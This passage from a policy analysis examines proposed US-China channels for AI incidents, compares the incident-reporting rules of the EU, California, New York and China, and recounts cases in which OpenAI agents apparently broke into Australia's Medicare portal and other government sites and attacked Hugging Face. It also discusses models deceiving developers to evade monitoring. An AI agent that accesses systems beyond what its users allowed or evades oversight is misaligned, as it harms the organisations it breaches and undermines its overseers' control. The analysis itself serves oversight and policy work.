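Karson and Koh would divide the channel's use into three tiers, each with its own conditions and procedure. They build on distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, draws between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Some such division seems necessary, because a monthly note about a new type of malfunction can go from one engineer to another in office hours, but a warning that stolen model weights are spreading has to reach someone immediately, even at night.

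They prefer civilian hosts because of the Chinese record. No channel is immune to political shocks, they write, but military ones may be especially sensitive. They would put the State Department in charge of the American side, partly because it already runs the American end of the nuclear centre. A State Department official directs that centre, with a military officer as deputy. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI, with a deputy from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That body already has agreements to evaluate leading American companies' models before release, so its staff would know whom to call.

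Karson and Koh consider having the Cyberspace Administration lead on the Chinese side instead of the foreign ministry, because that would give the Americans a more direct route to technical experts. The administration is both a state body and an organ of the Communist Party, and they say it should take part in its state role.

Both governments would have to recognise the channel formally and provide for its renewal, which would make it harder to let it lapse. But the channel would remain voluntary, so a government could renew it every year and still not respond to messages.

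Godek and Elmgren propose supporting the channel with a standing dialogue. Its members would agree on definitions of AI incidents, exchange information routinely, write the notification procedure, and review incidents afterwards. The reviews are an attractive idea, and the UN cyber directory has no equivalent. Even a brief joint review would let both sides find out why a message took nine hours to reach someone who could act on it.

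They also differ from the earlier proposal by including military subgroups alongside civilian ones. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as a stray autonomous drone. This division is reasonable as long as the caller knows which kind of system has gone wrong.

Ruhl, writing two years earlier, wanted one AI hotline for civilian and military systems, or at least an explicit agreement to discuss AI on existing hotlines. In one of his two examples, an American autonomous system loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China that the system's actions are unintended. In the other, China learns that an AI system built in a third country is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing may then have minutes to act together. The channel, as Bessent described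 it, would not cover the second example, because the AI system belongs to neither country.

Ruhl's legal model is the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents and certain planned missile launches. The AI equivalent could include advance notice of major training runs (the computing jobs that produce new models) and of new military AI systems. He values the older agreements partly because they reduced risk without first settling the wider rivalry, and he thinks an AI version could likewise leave aside disputes such as the one over American export controls on chips.

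Advance notice of training runs looks like the least promising part. A rival will see a missile launch anyway, so advance notice only assures it that the launch is a test, whereas notice of a training run may reveal something the rival doesn't know and would very much like to. Such notice made more sense in 2024, when American companies had to inform their own government about these runs.

The arrangement taking shape looks different from all of these because trade negotiators, rather than diplomats or AI regulators, have led the talks so far. This helps because Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their presidents. But neither man's office has staff who read model logs at night, and an AI channel that grew out of trade talks may be the first thing disrupted when those talks go badly.

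### Mistrust and false messages

Ruhl takes seriously the objection that China will not answer a contact line, since the party-state has a history of ignoring such tools. He sees this as a reason to work harder on building a shared habit of using them, as the Cuban missile crisis did for Washington and Moscow. But that habit grew out of the fear the crisis caused, which diplomats cannot recreate with a training programme.

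Karson and Koh think the fear may be developing on its own. Xi has repeatedly called for systems to warn of technological risks and respond to them, and has mentioned loss of control in particular. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The limited release of Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, seems to have prompted the US administration to tighten its oversight. If both governments feel threatened, neither can demand concessions in return for taking part, as China has done with earlier arrangements. This argument is persuasive about why the two would set up a channel, but weaker about whether they would use it when an incident has hit only one of them.

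American officials have also given China some reason for doubt. Bessent praised the agreement on human control, but in the same interview he called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said people were using them in cyberattacks. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's network and Beijing called it an accident, he would have to weigh that claim against what he already believed about Chinese models.

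A state that had attacked on purpose could use the channel to falsely blame a runaway AI agent. Leaders have made false claims over older lines. When President Carter protested over the hotline about the invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the country's government had asked for Soviet troops. Those troops had killed its leader two days earlier. A rival could also raise a false alarm to make the other side shut down a valuable system, or ask questions only to learn what the other side can detect.

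The best protection is to stick to statements that the other side can check. If A says that the traffic comes from a certain data centre and will stop at three o'clock, B can watch whether it does. B still will not know whether the agent acted by itself, because only A and its company can see the instructions, and a state attacker could also stop at three o'clock. But if the traffic stops, B's pharmacy will be working again, and its government will have more time to consider the motive. If the channel is voluntary, B also does not have to act on an alarm and can treat it as a lead to investigate.

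### Secrets and quarrels

Trump himself made the secrecy objection the day after the September summit. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said "I'm not looking to open it up" and argued that the country in the lead should not share. He said the United States was ahead of China by a year or more.

Even a brief incident notice can reveal sensitive information. If thieves steal an American company's model weights, telling Beijing might help stop them from spreading, but it would also reveal that the weights are available. A description of how an agent escaped its test environment might show what the agent can do. Karson and Koh would limit the channel to incident facts and require that it give neither side an advantage. This should usually be possible for malfunctions. The hospital needs to know which addresses to block, but not how A's company trained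 the agent. Stolen weights are harder, and a government would probably decide case by case whether to report them.

Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing models goes well beyond this and is harder to reconcile with Trump's remark. Keeping the plan separate from the incident channel might be wise, so that a dispute over test methods does not delay a warning.

The remaining worry is that one side will close the channel during a dispute, as China did with the maritime talks in 2022. The usual remedy is to have civilians host the channel, but the evidence for this is mixed. Russia suspended its main nuclear arms treaty with the United States in February 2023, when relations were at their worst in decades, but said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Russia's defence ministry, not a civilian body, runs its end of that link. The notices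 continued, presumably because neither country wants the other to mistake a test for an attack, whether civilians or the military run the link.

For AI, this suggests choosing a very small set of messages that both governments would want to receive even when they are not speaking about anything else, perhaps including "This is ours, it is not deliberate, and we are stopping it." Washington and Beijing could agree in advance to keep exchanging such messages when other talks stop. Either government could easily break that promise, but it would at least have to decide to do so, whereas in 2022 and 2023 communication on the military line simply stopped.

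The United States and China have some reason to hurry. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and their leaders met in Shenzhen amid new friction over American limits on AI chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be a good time to publish the names of the two offices and have one call the other.

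## Which AI incidents must be reported today, to whom and how fast?

A contact point for AI incidents will depend largely on what companies report to their own authorities. The EU, California and China already have reporting rules, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The European and American rules mostly apply only after somebody has been hurt or something important has broken down, and they tend to give the company days rather than hours to report. None of them seems to require an authority to warn a government outside the EU.

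In the hospital case, the company in A could obey all these rules, and A's duty officer might still have heard nothing by Saturday night.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who receives the report | Trigger | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most capable general-purpose models) | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
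| EU Code of Practice for the same models (voluntary) | As above | Serious incident, including theft of model weights | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the type | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Authority of the member state where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for some systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Formally 2 August 2026, in practice 2 December 2027 or later |
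| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if life is in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety incident, on lines close to California's | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| China, cyber incident measures | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial cyberspace office | Cyber incident rated "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | 1 November 2025 |
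| China, generative AI measures | The competent authorities | Illegal content or illegal use | No fixed number of hours | 15 August 2023 |

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act applies to companies that put AI on the European market, wherever they are based (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so American and Chinese developers that do so must report these incidents too.

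Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but developers that sign the Code of Practice accept fixed limits: two days for disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. The five-day category includes the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody has yet used them to hurt anyone. Signatories therefore agree to report some incidents that the Act's own definition doesn't cover.

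If B is an EU member and the company has signed the Code, the break-in at the hospital would probably count as a serious breach, and the company would have until Thursday to report it to the European Commission. The two-day limit would apply only if the disruption was irreversible, which is doubtful because the pharmacy system comes back on Monday. The company might also argue that a model still in testing falls outside the Act.

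China's cyber rules set much shorter deadlines, but the duty to report falls on whoever runs the network where the incident happens. The rules therefore suit a Chinese hospital under attack better than a Chinese company whose agent has broken into a hospital abroad. A victim can report within an hour because it only has to say that something is wrong, whereas an AI company has to work out whether its model was involved. China's separate measures on generative AI deal mainly with illegal content and would be poorly suited to a runaway agent.

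New York's reporting deadline is one-fifth as long as California's. Each further state measure, such as Illinois' SB 315, may require companies to report the same incident to another office.

### What the EU postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's third chapter to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73, which covers the reporting of serious incidents, is in a different chapter and keeps its date of 2 August 2026.

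But only providers of high-risk systems have to report under Article 73, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1, which does not yet apply. So although Article 73 is formally in force, it seems to bind almost nobody for now. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* accordingly counts incident reporting among the duties that come with the delayed high-risk regime.

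It will also start with a large gap, because the amended Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their makers significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A private hospital that buys an AI triage system in 2027 could therefore use it for years without its maker having to report incidents under Article 73, although the medical device rules may require reports.

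The postponement does not affect Article 55, which matters more for the kind of incident that would concern another government. Its duty on developers of the most capable models has applied since August 2025.

Once Article 73 applies, its deadlines will be fairly sensible. *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a company to report immediately once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after the company or the system's user becomes aware of the incident. After a death, a suspected link is enough to require a report. The company may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The authority that receives the report has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the European Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted.

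Under the Omnibus, incident reports go to the AI Office in Brussels instead of a national authority if the same company, or group of companies, makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the AI Office's wider enforcement role, which includes this change, among the package's main changes. Exceptions include systems that help to run critical infrastructure.

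Under Article 73 the report goes to the country where the incident occurred, but under the new rule the AI Office must promptly forward the relevant information to the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If an American company is represented in Ireland and its system harms patients in Poland, the company would report to the AI Office, which would have to inform Ireland. The AI Office would presumably tell Poland as well, but this provision does not require it to.

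### Eight contact points out of 27

The AI Act requires national contact points of a kind. Under Article 70 (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 70*), each member state must choose a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale obey the law, as its single point of contact. The state must also publish how to reach that contact electronically. The deadline was 2 August 2025.

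Seven months later, the Commission's list included contact points for eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The trade outlet Forkast reported that only nine states had fully designated their national authorities by June 2026. That figure covers more than the contact points, so the two figures do not show an increase from eight to nine. The Commission had warned in *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* that it might open infringement proceedings against states that failed to designate an authority. Instead, the Omnibus cites the slow creation of national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

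Fewer than a third of the states bound by the AI Act have named the contacts it requires, while about two-thirds of the UN's members have joined its voluntary cyber directory. The directory is easier to join, because a government can list an existing office. Under the AI Act, it must give an authority new powers and staff, and often pass a law first. Still, a roster for AI incidents would do better to start with offices that already exist.

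The European contacts would not be much use to B on a Saturday night in any case. Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes the German network regulator as the central contact for the Commission and for the other member states' authorities. An earlier version of the page, *Single point of contact*, listed planned tasks such as collecting information from market surveillance authorities. This work is done in office hours and is meant to help apply the law consistently.

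The Omnibus gives the contacts a further task. If a national authority suspects that a company under the AI Office's supervision has broken the Act, it can use its contact point to ask the AI Office to look into it. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will, which may be reasonable for an enforcement decision but is too slow for an emergency.

Articles 70 and 73 do not require anyone to warn states outside the EU. If B is not a member state, the warning stops at the Commission unless somebody there decides to pass it on. The Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have a confidentiality arrangement, but does not oblige them to. The Omnibus also limits the AI Office to using information from its investigations "only for the purpose of this Regulation". A cautious lawyer could take that as a reason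 not to warn a hospital in Africa. A short rule allowing the Office to share the bare facts of an ongoing danger would remove the doubt.

A foreign official would have to guess whom to contact about an AI incident in the United States or Britain. No US law designates a national contact for AI incidents. Developers deal with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the cybersecurity agency CISA takes cyber reports, and the Pentagon had still not finished its process for company reports in the autumn of 2026. Britain has the AI Security Institute, which tests models, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which handles cyberattacks and would probably get B's call. Neither British body seems to have a legal duty to collect reports of AI incidents from companies or to warn other states about them.

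### California's two definitions

The United States has no federal rule, and the most important American law is California's SB 53, because several of the leading developers are based in the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes the background. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

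California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (full text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Companies have to plan for and assess these risks.

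A "critical safety incident" is what they have to report. The law lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

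The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion therefore applies directly only to the second kind of incident. The fourth kind involves the risk of harm on that scale, and one injured person is enough for the first and third.

The hospital case might not meet any of these conditions on Saturday night. Nobody has stolen model weights, and the damage is far below $1 billion. If a patient is injured because the pharmacy cannot supply a drug, the company's loss of control of a model has caused bodily harm, and the company must report it within 15 days of discovering this. If other patients are in imminent danger, it must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If the agent also hid its tracks from the company, the fourth condition might apply without any injury, but the company would first have to decide that the deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe. That is hard to judge at night,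 and the company has an interest in the answer.

Under the 24-hour rule, a company can report to any suitable authority, including police or public safety agencies with jurisdiction, which could include B's own. For ordinary reports, California's emergency office or attorney general may, after strongly considering trade secrets and national security, pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. Foreign governments are not listed, so a report about B's hospital would have to go from the company to California and then to the federal government before it could reach B, and California can choose not to pass it on.

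Every frontier developer has to report, but the law's civil penalty, at most $1 million per violation, applies only to those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A smaller company with a very powerful model would have to report but would not face that fine. The law also allows members of the public to report incidents, so the hospital in B could perhaps submit its own account.

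### Ten incidents, eight criteria

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find out whether better rules would have caught the incidents that other countries need to know about. The team, most of whom work at a governance taskforce run by the non-profit Arcadia Impact, drew up eight criteria, partly from rules in health, finance and other fields, and applied them in order to ten incidents. The result for each incident is "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if other countries should get information or support, or "discard" if no international response is necessary.

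The criteria ask the following:

1. Was AI a cause, and with what confidence?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
3. Does the incident involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, stolen weights or loss of the developer's control? If so, it escalates at once, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should treat them as one?
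5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Does containing it require cooperation across borders?
7. Has irreversible damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

Five incidents escalated: a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, the mass production of sexualised fake images with xAI's Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a network of websites that fed disinformation into chatbots' training data. Two led to alerts. The researchers discarded the remaining three, which were an alleged ricin plot, the Israeli military's use of AI to select targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

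One of the two alerts, about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how the sequence works. Security researchers got into an exposed Moltbook database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, the keys that let programs log in to services. The case evidently passed the first two criteria, since AI was involved and no exclusion applied. It did not qualify for immediate escalation, because there was no weapon, no stolen model and no developer who had lost control, and it did not become part of a larger cluster.

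The actual harm scored only 2 to 3 at the fifth criterion, because researchers rather than thieves got in. That score was too low to escalate the case on severity, although the researchers judged that misuse of the keys could have raised the harm to 4 or 5. At the eighth criterion, the case counted as a near miss that revealed a wider weakness, so it produced an alert. If criminals had found the database first and attacked services in several countries, the case would have been escalated. None of the American or European laws would have clearly required anyone to report what actually happened.

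The hypothetical hospital case would move faster. If the company has lost control of its agent, the case escalates under the third criterion, before anyone knows how many patients were affected. Under California's law, by contrast, loss of control counts only once it has caused death or injury.

The researchers acknowledge that ten incidents are few and that other assessors might judge them differently. Another weakness is that they wrote the criteria and chose the incidents themselves. They had no independent answers to compare their results with, so the score of five, two and three shows how the framework handled these incidents but not how often it is right.

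It is unclear how two of the five escalated cases qualified under the framework's own rules. Gomez and colleagues report that the fake images and the psychological harm met the severity criterion once assessors had grouped many small events together, but also that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to add those scores up. Escalating them may still be sensible, but the decision seems to have come from the researchers' judgement rather than the criteria.

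The ricin plot failed the framework's first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI was a cause. It was therefore never assessed against the later criterion on weapons, which exists to catch such dangers early. A duty officer who suspected that a model had explained how to make ricin would not want to wait for proof. The framework would serve its purpose better if a plausible suspicion were enough to meet the first criterion, with a low confidence rating attached.

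### Why the rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues trace missed incidents to four patterns in how lawmakers design the rules. They argue that a reporting trigger works only if there is an agreed definition of the harm and somebody holds the data needed to measure it.

In the first pattern, a law requires a report only once harm is confirmed, even where the danger is visible much earlier. A developer can see that thieves have copied its weights but may never learn what they did with them. The paper rightly cites SB 53 as an example, but it misstates the trigger for reporting stolen weights as "death, bodily injury, or property damage". That wording comes from the law's whistleblower protections. The definition that governs companies' reports mentions only death and bodily injury, so the reporting rule is even narrower than the paper suggests. If thieves used a stolen model to empty thousands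 of bank accounts, the theft of the weights would not be reportable under that heading.

As the paper says, deception by a model is the only kind of incident in SB 53 that needs no confirmed harm. But the paper omits that the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, so fewer cases qualify than its description suggests.

The second pattern is that rules apply to incidents one at a time. At the peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Together they were plainly a serious harm, even if a single image might rate as moderate. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine IT incidents that share a root cause. AI developers could do the same with their own incidents, but combining them across companies would be harder because no developer sees the others' data.

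The third pattern is thresholds that nobody can apply in practice. The EU's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but a developer cannot easily find such a breach in its logs. At the other extreme, the paper cites SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion and warns that serious incidents could fall just below them. However, it conflates two Californian definitions. Those figures define a catastrophic risk, while a single injury can make theft or loss of control reportable. The gap is therefore smaller than the paper implies, but it does exist. The paper's own example, a cyber breach that causes psychological harm to some of 10,000 users, would probably still not be reportable, because the law requires bodily injury.

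The financial rules offer a middle way, with several measurable thresholds that a night-shift employee could check without a lawyer. Examples include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, or effects in at least two member states.

The fourth pattern concerns harm that has no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that in a given week about 500,000 ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental distress. Reporting rules would be triggered either constantly or never, depending on whether they treat this as an incident. The researchers propose setting a normal level and reporting unusual increases, as banks do with fraud losses. That seems right for a regulator, though companies would first have to agree on what to count. It has little bearing on a national contact point, which deals with sudden events.

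### Is an early warning worth the false alarms?

Triggers based on harm are fairly easy to check and produce few reports, and a company cannot easily deny that a patient has died. They also need not require complete proof, as the EU's "reasonable likelihood" rule shows. Their main drawback is that the report arrives after the harm, which may be too late to prevent the same harm at another hospital.

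*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) sets the trigger much earlier. Before releasing a powerful model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose certain dangers. One claim might be that it cannot help a given type of attacker break into a power grid. Any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. If a user got the model to plan such an attack, that would be reportable even if no attack followed.

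This makes sense because it ties the trigger to what the company itself promised. Ortega also points out that aviation and nuclear power already treat near misses or early warning signs as incidents. But the trigger could be extremely sensitive, because researchers constantly find new ways around models' safeguards, and almost every one weakens some claim. A developer might respond by making its claims vague, or by looking less hard for problems it would have to report. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, so it would leave out the agent in the hospital case, which the company was still testing.

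When real danger is rare, an early reporting trigger typically produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers see 1,000 unusual events in a year, of which five are the start of something serious. A trigger that catches four of the five, but also goes off for 5 per cent of the harmless events, produces about 54 reports, of which four are real. Each report is still worth handling if the harm a real warning could prevent is more than about 14 times the cost of handling one report, which is very likely true for a government agency that spends a day on each.

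Sending all 54 reports abroad would create work for every recipient, including small administrations like Vanuatu's. After twenty harmless alarms, they may not read the next one. A warning sent abroad can also offend a rival or reveal a company's secrets, which a visit from the home regulator normally would not.

Early triggers therefore make more sense for reports from companies to their own governments than for warnings between states. Even for company reports, a short list of early triggers would work better than a general duty to report anything worrying. Stolen weights and loss of control outside a test are good candidates for the list, because the developer can see them happen and there is little time to act. The health rules already treat a few diseases this way. For most other incidents, actual harm is probably a good enough trigger, provided that the reporting deadline runs from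 when harm is first suspected.

Voluntary reporting is a weaker alternative. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary systems in American health care missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. It recommends combining compulsory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. The compulsory reports matter most because AI companies see the early signs most clearly and, as Gomez and colleagues note, have the least incentive to report them.

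### A common form

Even when two countries receive reports of the same event, the reports may describe it quite differently. The OECD's non-binding *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025) tries to fix this with 29 criteria for recording an incident, which countries can adapt to their own laws. In September 2025, almost two months after the Act's deadline for guidance, the European Commission published draft guidance and its own template for Article 73 reports (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The EU wants its approach to fit with international work such as the OECD's incidents monitor, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

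Shared categories would help a country recognize when unusual failures in different places have the same cause. They would also make it easier to group incidents, as Gomez and colleagues want. But the OECD designed its framework mainly to help policymakers understand incidents and identify risky systems, and people dealing with an outage at a pharmacy won't have time to fill in its 29 fields.

California's form is closer to what a duty officer could use. It covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. For a message to B, the reasons could wait, but the form would also need to include whether the system is still running and the phone number of an engineer who can stop it.

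## What can a contact point do when a private company holds the facts and the controls?

A contact point can ask the company questions, order it to keep its records if the law allows, and pass its answers to the other government. It can't read the logs or switch off the model, so its usefulness depends on whether the company knows what happened and is willing to say so. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about eight weeks to find out and another four to tell Australia. During those four weeks, OpenAI's chief executive met Australia's deputy prime minister, so a clearer place to report would not have solved the problem by itself.

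### What the duty officer in A lacks

When B's official reaches A's duty officer on Saturday night, the officer has a time, a network address and perhaps the name of a data centre. The company has nearly everything else. Its logs record what the agent was told to do, the steps it took and the machines it contacted, so they can show whether the traffic came from the company, and it employs the people who can read them. It also has the model's weights, so its engineers can run the same model again and see whether it repeats the behaviour. The company can stop the agent by ending the job or cutting its network access.

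Giving the logs to a government would be of limited help because searching them takes so much computing power and staff. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaving agents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. AI models flag suspicious material and people then examine it. No foreign ministry could run such a search over a weekend, and very few AI safety institutes could.

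Outsiders could not have reproduced the Medicare breach either. According to documents summarised by Information Age, the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so there were no customers to complain and outsiders had no public version to test. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

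For such quiet intrusions, the company may be the only source of information, and it has a lot to lose by talking.

A government that relies on such a source may also wrongly reassure the public. When Australia announced the breach, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's contacts with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He may have been repeating what he had been told, but documents released two months later show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it not public, on at least five federal and state websites.

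### Eighty-four days

The main dates are these:

- 18 June 2026: An OpenAI agent gets into the Medicare statistics portal. In Australia it is already early on 19 June.
- 12 August: By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach.
- 1 September: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meets Marles. The breach does not come up.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia.
- 15 September: Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, and takes the portal offline.
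- 24 September: Prime Minister Albanese announces the breach.
- 6 October: Kwon apologises at the hearing in Sydney.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the delay between the breach and the email as 84 days. The true interval was about 83 days, as the paper seems to have used a Californian start date and an Australian end date. About 55 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and another 29 passed before the email. Some staff may have known a little before 12 August, in which case the company kept quiet for more than 29 days.

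No contact point in either country could have shortened the first 55 days. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack in July prompted it to review billions of past agent runs. Better monitoring inside the company might have caught it sooner. Kwon promised that OpenAI would do more monitoring while new models are in training and would review agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

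A better contact could have shortened the other 29 days, but perhaps by less than one might expect. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. The company did not spend the 29 days looking for someone to contact. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's coverage, describes a meeting between Altman and Marles. It took place 20 days after the security team had documented the breach. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the breach by then, but the company could evidently reach the top of the Australian government when it wanted to.

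A named contact might still have made it easier to send an incomplete message. A security team with half the facts will hesitate to contact a minister, and the company's lawyers may hesitate even more. It is easier to send two lines to an office that expects them and knows that details will follow.

OpenAI found no sign that the agent had taken patient records, but the weakness in the portal remained open for 34 days after OpenAI had documented it, and somebody else could have used it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time between detecting a weakness and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. An obscure statistics portal may not attract attackers that fast, but a month is still a long time to leave it exposed.

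The email's wording probably didn't help. It first notified Services Australia of a security vulnerability, much as a stranger reporting a bug would, and only then explained what the model had done. According to Antena 3, OpenAI's legal and security teams used AI to draft parts of the email, but employees checked and sent the final version.

The US government seems to have had no role. No published account mentions an American agency passing on a warning, and the Australians dealt with OpenAI directly. The Signals Directorate contacted the company's Australian staff on 16 September. The next day it helped arrange a call for 22 September with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, says Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, but the tabled documents record several conversations on 19 September.

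Five days is a long time for a close ally's intelligence agency to wait for that call. An American contact point with the security team's after-hours phone number might have arranged the call within hours, but there is no sign that the Australians asked for such help.

### What OpenAI and governments have promised since

OpenAI apologised on 29 September and promised a task force with independent Australian experts to work on notification and coordination with the government, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. A week later, Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned to warn people "even with partial information" and to alert several parts of a government at once.

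The promise sounded weaker by 15 October. Two days earlier, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, had said that his country and others wanted the major AI firms to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, replied that the company gets in touch immediately once it is "confident that we've identified something", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. He did not commit to a time limit, and the desire to be confident had already delayed the Australian notice.

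Lehane made a fair point when he said that some governments want a thorough analysis before the company contacts them, while others want to know as soon as the company does. He would let each government set its own deadline but thought a common set of standards would help.

The Australian notice was one of many. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. It lets each organisation decide whether to be named, and otherwise publishes only a general account. This is considerate, but it means outsiders cannot check how quickly the other notices went out or whether they reached the right people. Victims may also want to keep incidents quiet. On 18 September, the security chief of Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent.

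Australia's government published the 18 recommendations of its rapid review on 10 November, but not the findings. The third recommendation asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* makes a stronger claim, that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue.

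Ministers intend to make reporting compulsory through legislation planned for 2027 and a new regulator. But *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman, notes that ministers have not yet defined an incident, said which companies the rules will cover or explained what "rapidly" means.

The new regulator will also need people who can question a company's engineers. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where such people were in the plan, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A contact point would need them just as much.

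### Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI was best placed to stop the agents, but for four days after the announcement it apparently did not know that they were its own.

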